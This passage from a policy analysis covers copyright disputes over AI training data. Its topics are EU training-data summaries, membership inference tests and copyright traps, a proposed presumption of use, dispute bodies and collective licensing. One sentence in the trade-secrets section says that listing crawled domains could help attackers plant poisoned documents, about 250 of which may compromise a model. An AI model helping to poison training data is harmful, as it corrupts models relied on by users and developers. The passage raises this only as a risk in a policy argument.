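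US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing articles, and Bogen and colleagues discuss whether such an order could extend to a whole model. Destroying a $900 million model for infringing the copyright in one novel would be disproportionate, so a judge would probably prefer to award damages or require a filter. The case for destruction is stronger when the provider trained the model mostly on pirated works.

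Destroying the dataset first can make the other kinds of removal harder. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told IAPP that requiring companies to destroy training data soon after use could have unintended consequences. A provider that no longer has a copy of a novel can't easily train its model to forget the book or build a filter that recognises it. The novel's author may also lose the best evidence that the provider used it.

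## How can anyone find out whether a work was used in training?

An author who wants a provider to pay for her novel, or to remove it, first has to show that the provider trained on it. Pages of the book in the model's output are good evidence, but most models can't reproduce much of most books. Without such output, she has to rely on what the provider discloses, voluntarily or under a court order, or on a statistical test of the model.

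### What the training-data summary must contain

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the summary that every provider must publish under the AI Act. The provider gives the total size of the data in very broad ranges (the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens) and explains how it respected opt-outs. How much it must say about each source depends on the source's type.

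| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if available, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed works | Whether it has licences and for what type of content, but not from whom |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers, the dates, the types of site and a list of the largest domains |
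| User data | Which of its products and services the data came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated the data |

The list of scraped websites must cover the top 10% of domains, measured by how much content the provider took from each. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, while a small firm that scraped the same domains would have to name 1,000.

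The template doesn't require providers to list individual works, because the Act requires only a summary. An author's own website is probably too small to appear on the list of domains. Even if a forum with extracts from her novel is listed, she won't know whether the provider kept those pages. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

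Another gap concerns Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. It counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relies on it has to name it but doesn't have to list the domains inside it. An author can search the archive's index for her site if she knows which version the provider used.

In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, criticizes the Commission for accepting approximate ranges instead of exact figures for dataset size and composition. The AI Office can fine a provider for an inadequate summary, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work.

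### What providers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

Providers published more summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 in August. By early December, its running assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, and another 46 models seemed to lack a required one. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

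The lab grades each summary on up to 242 points, giving more weight to the important ones. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
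| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), explains the low grades. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most said they used Common Crawl without giving the version, so an author couldn't look up her site in it. Some, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers, which makes it hard for website owners to block them. In other entries, providers said only that they "may" filter out illegal content.

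A low grade doesn't prove a breach of the Act, because the lab also counts optional fields. In the January study, one researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, which is weaker than two independent assessments. A provider can also get a good grade while disclosing very little. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information. Outsiders also can't check whether a provider's statements are true. But the domain lists are missing regardless of the scoring method, and they are the part an author needs most.

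According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in August that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the form or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Providers are no more forthcoming in the US. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions under California's training-data law, which requires no more than a high-level summary.

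### Trade secrets and confidential disclosure

Training data is one of the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets, according to Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). Developers spend a lot of money working out which sources to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. A competitor that knew these choices could skip much of that work. The Commission partly accepted this argument for secrecy, so the template doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix or the names of licensors.

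Publishing a list of the sites a provider crawls most heavily could also help attackers decide where to plant poisoned documents, about 250 of which may be enough to compromise a model. But attackers can already guess many of the large sites, so publishing the list probably adds less risk than it first appears to.

Rightsholders want more than the template gives them. In its reply to the European AI Office's 2024 consultation, the Society of Audiovisual Authors asked for the names of the actual websites, the rightsholders who had granted licences and the other third parties that supplied content. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider user rights, asked the Office for a list of top domains weighted by their share of the data, and said trade secrets shouldn't prevent this. Its members include Wikimedia Europe and the Internet Archive, so the demand for more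 detail doesn't come only from people who hope to be paid.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the filters and proportions, which take skill to work out and do little to help an author find out whether her book was used. It is much weaker for the names of websites, since a list without quantities reveals only part of how the training data was put together.

Providers could disclose some information privately. Collecting societies need to know which works a provider used so that they can pay the right authors, and the Society of Audiovisual Authors accepts that this may require more detail than should be made public. It offers to receive the details in confidence during licensing negotiations, as its members already do with other business information. This answers most of the trade-secret objection, but only when the provider is willing to negotiate, and the society reported that AI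 companies seemed uninterested. It also doesn't help authors who belong to no collecting society or who want to refuse a licence.

A provider could instead let rightsholders search an index of its training data without seeing the rest. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, showed in 2025 that such a search is practical even for very large datasets. Its tool OLMoTrace matches passages in the output of its open OLMo models against trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. Images and audio are harder to search than text, because finding a cropped photograph or a re-recorded song means looking for similar items rather than exact matches, which produces more errors.

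### Evidence through the courts

A lawsuit can force a provider to disclose what it would otherwise keep secret. In the US, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In 2024, after a group of authors sued OpenAI, the company agreed to let their lawyers inspect its training data. To protect the company's secrets, the lawyers had to work in a secured room, on a computer without internet access.

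EU law has a narrower version. Under the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a court can order a company to produce evidence it controls, while protecting confidential information. The claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports the claim. GEMA could show the Munich court song lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. A novelist whose book the model can't reproduce may have nothing comparable, and a summary of the training data that omits domain names won't help her much.

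### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on. The tester runs the text through the model and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted it:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the test flags the text as used.

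A model has a low loss on a standard contract even if it never saw that contract, because all such contracts are alike. Stronger tests therefore train other models with and without the text and check which group the suspect model resembles. This is far too expensive for a large commercial model. Many commercial services also don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the loss, so outsiders can't run the simpler test either.

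The bigger problem is that a single text leaves very little trace in a model trained on a huge dataset. A novel of 130,000 tokens makes up about 1 in 115 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token dataset, and the model may train on it only once. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found that tests for whether the Pythia models had trained on a text barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed some earlier successes to the unused texts being more recent than the used ones, which let a test do well just by picking up on signs of when a text was written.

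Hayes and colleagues tried the compute-intensive kind of test in a 2025 study, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training many reference models of up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic settings the test scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. At a score of 0.7, the test would rank a random unused text as more likely to have been used than a random used one 30% of the time. Many verdicts on individual texts also varied so much with the randomness of training that they were no better than a coin flip.

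Works are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data, and the test scored 0.90 on passages planted ten times. Like extraction, it therefore works best for bestsellers and worst for obscure books, whose authors have the least other evidence.

### What a positive result means

Suppose a test flags 5% of the works a provider trained on and 1% of those it didn't, and authors submit 1,000 works for testing. How much anyone should trust a flag depends on how many of the 1,000 the provider trained on.

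| Works actually used | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 21% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, there are 950 unused works to produce false flags and only 50 used ones to produce correct flags. If s is the share of submitted works that the provider used, the chance that a flagged work was really used is

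0.05 × s / (0.05 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s))

A judge would need a rough estimate of s before giving the flag any weight, but s is close to the point in dispute. Evidence that the provider downloaded a particular pirate library would help, because s would then be high for the books in that library.

A negative result is almost no evidence that a work wasn't used. If the provider used 500 of the works, the test leaves 970 unflagged, of which 475 (49%) were used. So a provider can't rely on such a test to show that it didn't use a work either.

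The 1% false-positive rate is doubtful in practice. Zhang, Das, Kamath and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider can't measure it, because that would require retraining the model without the work, which only the company can do. They consider two kinds of evidence sound: getting the model to reproduce a work, and testing for specially planted text.

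### Whole collections and planted text

A flag on a single work is weak evidence, but testing many works together gives a clearer answer. If a provider used all 1,000 works in a collection, the test above would flag about 50. If it used none, the test would flag about 10, give or take about three. A result near 50 would therefore be strong evidence that the provider had used much of the collection.

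This still assumes that the false-positive rate is right for these works. If they are unusually predictable and the true rate is 5%, the test would flag 50 even if the provider had used none of them. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia, Papernot and colleagues (2024) address this by comparing the suspect collection with similar texts the model can't have seen, such as an author's unpublished drafts. Their method identified which parts of a large public dataset the Pythia models had trained on, without any false positives. However, few authors have enough unpublished writing that closely resembles their published work. A positive result also applies only to the collection as a whole, so a collecting society could use it to open negotiations but not to decide which members to pay.

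Planting text gives publishers a test with a known false-positive rate. A publisher generates 1,000 random sentences, picks one at random, hides it on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher calculates the model's loss on all 1,000. If the provider never trained the model on the website, the planted sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

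It is hard to make a model memorize a planted sentence. Meeus, Shilov, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted made-up sequences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave a detection score of about 0.75, while tests failed to detect shorter or less frequent ones. A publisher would have to hide a lot of made-up text in its pages, and deduplication may remove most of it unless the copies differ slightly. The method also can't help with works that providers collected before anyone planted a marker.

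### Should the law presume that a provider used a work?

Because authors can rarely prove that their works were used in training, and providers know what they collected, some lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof to providers. Under a presumption of use, a court treats a work as used unless the provider shows otherwise.

France has come closest to adopting such a presumption. Under a bill by Senator Laure Darcos, it would apply in civil disputes once a clue from the model's development, deployment or output makes it plausible that the work was used, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an automated news digest. Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the Senate adopted the bill unanimously in April 2026. The National Assembly, the lower house, has yet to debate it. Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports that the Assembly didn't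 get to the bill on 11 June and that the authors' society LaScam protested. The Assembly ran out of time again on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). On 17 November, the bill had already slipped to seventh on the agenda, and the content of a compromise amendment was still unclear.

The European Parliament also called for a rebuttable presumption in a March 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose an EU law on the subject.

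Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposes the French bill, citing technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and would prefer a tax. Industry groups warn that some models could become unavailable in France but haven't named any (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, 2026). Biga's policy brief, which Meta funded, lists a presumption of use among the major barriers to data access. The most serious legal objection is in *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), a Journal du Net opinion article, which argues that it is impossible to prove a work wasn't used, as the bill would require, and that the bill would multiply lawsuits.

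For text, a provider may be able to rebut the presumption if it has kept its training data or a searchable index of them. It can search for distinctive passages from the novel. If it finds none, and an independent expert confirms that the index is complete, that is good evidence that it didn't use the book. The presumption concerns only use, so a provider that fails to rebut it can still argue that it had a licence or that the text and data mining exception applied.

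The objection is stronger in other cases. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can't search the original training data. A provider may also have deleted old data because the EU exception limits how long it can keep copies. A presumption would then penalise it for lacking data that another rule required it to delete. Keeping fingerprints of the texts instead of full copies might resolve the conflict, though fingerprints are less reliable when the wording varies. Lawmakers also have to decide whether a provider "used" the novel if the search finds three paragraphs of it quoted in a book review.

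How often the presumption is wrong also depends on what counts as a plausible clue. Suppose a court accepted a flag from the test above, and the provider had used only 50 of the 1,000 works. The presumption would then cover about 12 works, including 9.5 that the provider had not used. If the provider could disprove nine in ten of the false claims, about one wrong result would remain alongside 2.5 correct ones. If it could disprove none, nearly four in five results would be wrong.

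A presumption is therefore fair only if the clue is strong and the provider had a realistic chance to keep the evidence that would clear it. A long passage from the book in the model's output would be a strong enough clue, as would proof that the provider downloaded a dataset containing the book, but a single membership inference result would not. The rule should apply to models trained after it takes effect, with an exception for companies that only modify another provider's model. Providers could keep a searchable record for these models from the start, at little cost compared with training. Whoever decides a dispute could then ask for a search of the record before applying the presumption.

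## Who should settle disputes over removal and disclosure?

Suppose the novelist has some evidence that a provider trained on her book. She wants the provider to tell her whether it did and, if so, to keep the book out of its next model. She can complain to the provider, go to the AI Office or sue, but she is unlikely to get a decision at a reasonable cost for one book.

### Where an author can complain now

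Under Measure 1.5 of the Code of Practice, rightsholders can complain to providers that have signed the Code, either directly or through a collecting society. According to the full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must act on complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but may disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one it has already answered. NEMO, a network of museum organisations, notes in its summary *Second draft of AI Code of Practice* that an earlier draft let providers take measures against "frequent unfounded complaints".

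A complaint has to concern a breach of the Code's copyright commitments. The novelist can complain that a crawler ignored her robots.txt file, or that the provider does too little to stop its model from reproducing her chapters. But the commitments don't require the provider to tell her whether it used her book, or to remove the book from a trained model. The measure sets no deadline, and the provider judges its own conduct. Meta and xAI haven't signed the copyright chapter.

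The novelist can't use the AI Office's public complaint tool for this dispute. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which include the copyright duties, and about other EU laws, such as copyright law.

The EU AI Act's *Article 89* gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, the right to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) provides a form for these complaints. A publisher that had built a reading assistant on a model could use the form to complain about the model provider's copyright policy. The publisher would have to give its name, and the provider could get access to the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering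 Google and Meta systems* (2026). Few companies will want to complain under their own name about a supplier they depend on. A provider's employees can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

Even a successful complaint to the AI Office wouldn't settle a dispute over one book. Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the Office should check whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published its summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The Office could fine a provider that routinely ignored opt-outs, but it wouldn't tell the novelist whether her book was affected, and she wouldn't receive the fine. This limit is sensible, since an enforcement team of 38 people can't examine millions of works.

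A court can order a provider to disclose evidence, stop infringing and pay damages. But in the EU the loser generally pays the winner's reasonable costs. Suppose the claim is worth €3,000, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay per book, and each side spends €30,000 on lawyers. If the novelist wins, she gets €3,000 and recovers her costs. If she loses, she pays €60,000. With p as her chance of winning, suing makes financial sense only if

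p × 3,000 > (1 − p) × 60,000

which means that p must be above about 95%. The legal costs are invented, but hardly any claim in such unsettled law is that safe.

Some countries have cheaper courts. In England, a small claims procedure covers copyright disputes worth up to £10,000. The US Copyright Claims Board can award up to $30,000, but the defendant can opt out, and a provider facing thousands of similar claims probably would.

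### Existing bodies that could serve as models

Lawmakers wouldn't have to invent a new body from nothing. The table compares six existing procedures.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Certified bodies under the Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms | Not binding |
| Redress under Article 17(9) of the 2019 copyright directive | Users whose uploads a platform has blocked | Leaves the way to court open |
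| Mediation at the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) or the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Both sides, by agreement | Binding only if they settle |
| German arbitration board for collecting societies | Either side of a licensing dispute | Binding unless one side objects |
| UK Copyright Tribunal | Mostly people who need a licence | Binding, with appeal on points of law |
| Claims process in the Anthropic settlement | Owners of the listed books | Binding under the settlement |

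Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, national authorities certify independent bodies to review platforms' decisions about posts and accounts. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes its work in detail. Users file disputes for free, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

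From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions in an average of 65 days, much faster than most courts. But 72% were default decisions, made because the platform had sent no content. In the cases it could review, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Platforms don't have to follow its decisions, and it still lacks consistent information on whether they do.

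The share of default decisions depended on who held the evidence. When users complained that a platform had left up harmful content, about a third of the decisions were defaults, partly because reviewers could often follow a link to the post. When a platform had removed the content, the share was about two-thirds. For suspended accounts, Appeals Centre Europe could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. A dispute over training data resembles one over a suspended account, because only the company can see the evidence, while a dispute over a chatbot that recites a novel is more like one over a post that is still online, because people outside the company can see the output.

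Companies may also have reasons not to share evidence. Black Belt News Network (2025) reported that Appeals Centre Europe decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes in its first months. YouTube said it couldn't share users' data because the body lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. Model providers would surely raise similar objections about trade secrets, so a new body would need secure access to evidence before it took its first case. The existing bodies can't simply take on AI disputes, because the law they work under covers online platforms and not model providers as such. Appeals Centre Europe also excludes copyright from its work.

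Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload platforms responsible for infringing material, and paragraph 9 protects users whose uploads a platform blocks by mistake. Rightsholders must justify their requests to block something, and a person must review the decision to block it. EU countries must also offer out-of-court redress. In an AI dispute, the complaint would come from the author instead of the uploader, but the duty to justify a removal request would still be worth copying, to deter false requests.

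Mediation depends on both sides wanting a deal. The EUIPO's mediation service deals mainly with trade marks and designs, while WIPO, a United Nations agency, also offers mediation and arbitration in copyright disputes. Either could help a collecting society and a provider agree on a licence in private, but they can't make a provider take part.

The German board is harder to avoid, because anyone who wants to sue over a collecting society's rates generally has to go to it first. The board proposes a settlement, which takes effect unless one side objects in time, and a dissatisfied party can still go to court. The UK tribunal can change a licence's terms to what it considers reasonable. Both bodies have long experience of pricing large catalogues of works, but neither was set up to find out whether a provider used a particular book.

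### What the Anthropic settlement adds

The claims process in Bartz v Anthropic has handled far more works than Appeals Centre Europe has handled disputes. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Nearly 120,000 rightsholders took part, according to The Law Reporters' *Thousands of Authors Seek Share of Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) called the effort to notify rightsholders the best practicable.

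The process could handle so many books because nobody had to argue about each one. The parties compiled a single list of eligible works from the pirate libraries, and owners then only had to claim a listed book. Most remaining disputes are about how to divide the money, for example between an author and her publisher. Claimants can ask the administrator who else has claimed their book and what percentage the other claimants want (Pawlak, 2026, *Class Members in Anthropic Settlement Can Request Report on Their Claim*). If the claimants can't agree, a special master, an independent expert appointed by the court, decides.

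The list also left out most of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the pirate collections held around seven million works, but the settlement excluded foreign works and those without a US copyright registration. Only about 7% remained. A European body couldn't apply a registration test, because copyright in Europe doesn't depend on registration, so it would have more claims to deal with and no official register to check them against.

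The settlement was also slow by the standards of an out-of-court body. The authors sued in August 2024, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The administrator sent notices about the status of each claim in early September, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic agreed to pay only after the court had certified a class of authors and the company faced potentially enormous damages. A new body would have the settlement's efficient claims process, but it could not put that pressure on providers unless lawmakers gave it some power of its own.

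### Proposals for new procedures

In Europe, several public bodies have asked for better ways to settle disputes between rightsholders and AI companies. Most of their proposals concern payment or information, and none would create a tribunal to decide whether a provider must remove a work.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closest to naming who should settle disputes over disclosure. It suggests making the EUIPO a trusted intermediary that would manage a list of opt-outs and tell rightsholders when providers had used their works. The EUIPO could also assess whether providers were disclosing everything they should. The resolution calls for providers to handle complaints within set time limits and offer effective redress. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and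 generative AI*).

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) is more cautious and doesn't propose a dispute body. The Commission is finishing a study of a register that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works whose owners have opted out. It will also explore ways to help rightsholders get information, conclude licences and enforce their rights.

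Denmark has pushed hardest for arbitration. While it held the EU Council's rotating presidency in 2025, it asked the other governments about several options, listed in the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). One was an "AI-ombudsman" who would help the two sides talk and keep the companies' data confidential. Another was final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one.

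Suppose a group of publishers asks for €10 million a year and the provider offers €1 million. If the arbitrator thinks €4 million is fair, the provider's offer wins because it is closer. If the publishers had asked for €6 million, their offer would have won. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, and many disputes should be settled before the arbitrator has to choose.

*Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026) describes the Danish version. Either side can ask the culture minister to start the procedure if the other refuses to negotiate or the talks aren't progressing, and the other side then has to take part. The arbitrator considers what the content is worth to the platform, what it cost to produce, and the effects on society and competition, then makes an enforceable decision. Jensen says the Australian model it is based on got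 Google and Meta to negotiate. Meta later announced that it wouldn't renew its Australian news deals, so the effect may not last.

Jensen wrote for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members. In April 2026, the Assembly's non-binding resolution *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026) adopted his recommendation that member states introduce compulsory final-offer arbitration and a presumption of use.

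EU governments were less enthusiastic. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Stocktaking Paper* (2025) reports that around half of those that replied wanted no new rules on press publishers' rights for the time being. Some of the others were open to EU-level arbitration for the press. A majority wanted immediate action on AI, but the paper lists collective licensing and a presumption of use as possible measures, not arbitration. In Denmark itself, an expert group recommended only a pilot scheme for press publications, according to RettighedsAlliancen, a Danish anti-piracy organisation.

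Final-offer arbitration suits disputes over price. It is a poor way to find out whether a provider used a novel, because an arbitrator can't settle a question of fact by choosing the more reasonable offer. It is also no help to an author who doesn't want to license her work at any price.

### How a body for AI disputes could work

A body for removal and disclosure disputes could combine the speed of the Digital Services Act bodies with the single list of works that made the Anthropic settlement manageable. A case might go like this:

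1. An author or a collecting society submits the work, proof of ownership and some reason to think the provider used it.
2. An independent expert searches the provider's training data, or an index of them, on the provider's premises.
3. The expert reports whether the work is there, from which source and in how many copies, but reveals nothing else about the data.
4. The body proposes a remedy, which takes effect unless one side goes to court within a fixed period.

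Authors' societies should be able to bring claims for all their members at once. If 10,000 authors ask about the same pirate library, the expert can run one search for all of them. Authors who don't belong to a society should still be able to bring their own claims.

Using the expert would resolve most of the trade-secret objection, because the author would never see the data. If the provider refused access or had destroyed its records without good reason, the body could presume that the provider had used the work. Appeals Centre Europe already issues similar default decisions, but platforms can ignore them. A default finding would carry more weight if the author could use it as evidence in court.

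The choice of remedies matters more here than on a social network, where the platform can restore a post. The body could order a provider to disclose its use of the book, delete stored copies and leave the book out of future training. It could also order an output filter if the model recites the text. It shouldn't routinely order the provider to remove the book from the model's parameters, because doing so is either very expensive or unreliable. Compensation could make up for part of what the provider can't undo.

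It is harder to decide whether the outcome should be binding. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to a court. In Alassini, a 2010 ruling on telephone disputes, the EU's Court of Justice held that parties could be required to try to settle out of court first, provided that the procedure didn't, among other things, produce a binding decision, substantially delay a lawsuit or cost the parties much. A proposal that either side can reject seems to meet the first condition, but a rich provider might reject every proposal. Lawmakers could discourage this by making the provider pay the author's full costs if it gets no better result in court than the proposal offered.

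Providers could also agree to arbitration in advance, perhaps through a new commitment in the Code of Practice. The winning party could then enforce an award in most countries, including the US, under a 1958 United Nations convention. This would help against providers with few assets in Europe, but not against those that refuse to agree to arbitration.

### Who pays, and how to handle a flood of claims

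A fee of several hundred euros would deter most authors with a single book from filing a claim, but free filing would let people use software to submit thousands. The number of complaints can grow quickly. *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 cases in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

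Deciding individually on the 440,490 books claimed in the Anthropic settlement would take about 43 years at a rate of 10,285 decisions a year. Hiring more staff won't solve this delay on its own. Grouping claims by dataset would help much more, as would rejecting repeated claims, which the Code already allows providers to do.

A small deposit, refunded when a claim succeeds, would deter speculative claims. With a deposit of €20, an author with good evidence risks very little, while someone who files 10,000 speculative claims and wins 1% of them loses €198,000. Providers could cover the remaining costs through fees, because they hold the data and can keep these costs down by maintaining a searchable index. Start-ups may need a lower rate. The fees should go to a public body that serves everyone, because private bodies that compete for claimants could attract more of them by deciding in their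 favour.

### Objections to a new body

Lawyers may object that private arbitrators would be deciding questions that the courts haven't settled. Courts in Munich and London, for instance, reason differently about whether a memorised song is a copy. Arbitrators who get their authority from a private agreement can't ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, and other authors would learn nothing from confidential rulings. The Code leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts.

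This is a good reason to limit the body to questions of fact, at least at first. It can find out whether a book was in the dataset, whether the author's opt-out was online on the day of the crawl, and whether the model reproduces the text when prompted. Answering any of these questions could resolve a dispute or make a court case much cheaper. So that others can use its findings, the body should publish them without the provider's secrets.

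The imbalance of power is a more serious concern. A provider will appear before the body hundreds of times and learn which arguments work, while the novelist will appear once. Jensen points out that even regulators can't match the legal budgets of the largest technology companies. Out-of-court procedures can worsen the imbalance if they push weak claimants into private settlements. Collecting societies can offset some of it because they also appear often. Letting experts investigate on their own initiative would help authors without lawyers.

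Providers can reasonably object to answering to another authority, because the AI Office, several national courts and data protection regulators might already be interested in the same training run. One EU-wide body would be better than 27 national ones, and claimants should not be able to pursue the same claim there and in court at the same time. Filing a claim with the body should also pause the deadline for going to court, or authors would have to sue anyway to protect their rights.

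A body that settles these disputes is worthwhile only if it can offer a useful remedy, and an author may want something the provider can readily do. An author who learns that the provider used her book can negotiate, and the provider can keep any copies it finds out of future training. But she will probably be disappointed if she insists that the current model forget every trace of her novel, whoever decides the case.

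### Would collective licensing make most disputes unnecessary?

Under a collective licence, a society representing authors lets the provider use its members' works and divides the payment among them. The provider no longer needs to negotiate with each author or work out whose opt-out it has missed. In its reply to the European AI Office's 2024 consultation, the Society of Audiovisual Authors called this the best way to handle opt-outs, since the societies could deal with authors who object. It also wanted providers to be liable if they refused a licence that a society offered on fair terms.

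Denmark's Copyright License Tribunal could resolve disputes if extended collective licensing covered AI, as the Danish expert group wants, according to RettighedsAlliancen. An ordinary licence from a collecting society covers only its members' works. Extended collective licensing lets a representative society license non-members' works too, unless they opt out. Article 12 of the 2019 directive allows EU countries to use it in defined areas.

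Such licences have been hard to arrange. Societies in several EU countries are allowed to grant extended licences for press publications, but the Council of the EU reports that they have granted few and that some countries have no society to grant them. One likely reason is that providers have little incentive to pay while they can argue that the text and data mining exception already covers their training.

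A compulsory licence would remove that problem. A committee of the Indian government proposed one in December 2025, under which authors couldn't refuse and a central organisation would collect the money. But many authors don't want their work used this way, even for payment. Jensen cites a joint statement by European organisations of writers, journalists and translators, which says that most of them strictly oppose the use of their work to develop generative AI. The European Parliament also insists that rightsholders remain free to refuse, and rejects a global licence in return for a flat payment. It prefers voluntary licences for each sector.

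Licensing also requires some of the information that providers are reluctant to disclose. Suppose a provider pays €50 million a year for a million books. After 10% for administration, an equal split gives each book €45. This is simple, but a novel the provider copied once would earn as much as one it copied a thousand times. To divide the money more fairly, the society would need data on which works the provider used and how often. Its members may then argue about their shares, as authors and publishers are doing in the Anthropic settlement.

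Collective licensing is still the better solution for payment. Most authors will never recover enough from a single claim to justify investigating it, and a tribunal for collecting societies can set a fair price for all of them at once. Collective licensing would leave a dispute body with fewer but harder cases that a payment of €45 a year would not resolve, such as those of authors who refused a licence and suspect that the provider used their books anyway, or whose novels a chatbot recites beyond what the licence allows.

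## How do these obstacles affect one another?

An author who refuses to license her novel and wants it removed from a model needs engineers who can find it, a clear rule on whether the provider must act, and someone to settle any dispute. Providers can't deal with these needs one at a time, because filters, training data and conversation logs serve several purposes, and a step that solves one problem often makes another worse.

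### Liability that depends on engineering

Advocate General Szpunar proposed a test under which a provider is liable for a chatbot's infringing answers if it hasn't taken credible and effective countermeasures. If the Court adopts this test, a provider's liability will depend on how well its filters work, and filtering gets harder as models and their audiences grow.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day that could draw out a protected text. The model starts to recite the text in 5% of them and a filter catches 99% of the recitations, so five a day reach users. The provider then releases a larger model, which attracts three times as many such requests and recites in 20% of them. The same filter now lets through 60 recitations a day. An engineer could call the filter as effective as before because it blocks the same share, but users receive twelve times as many copies. Szpunar doesn't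 specify which of these measures counts.

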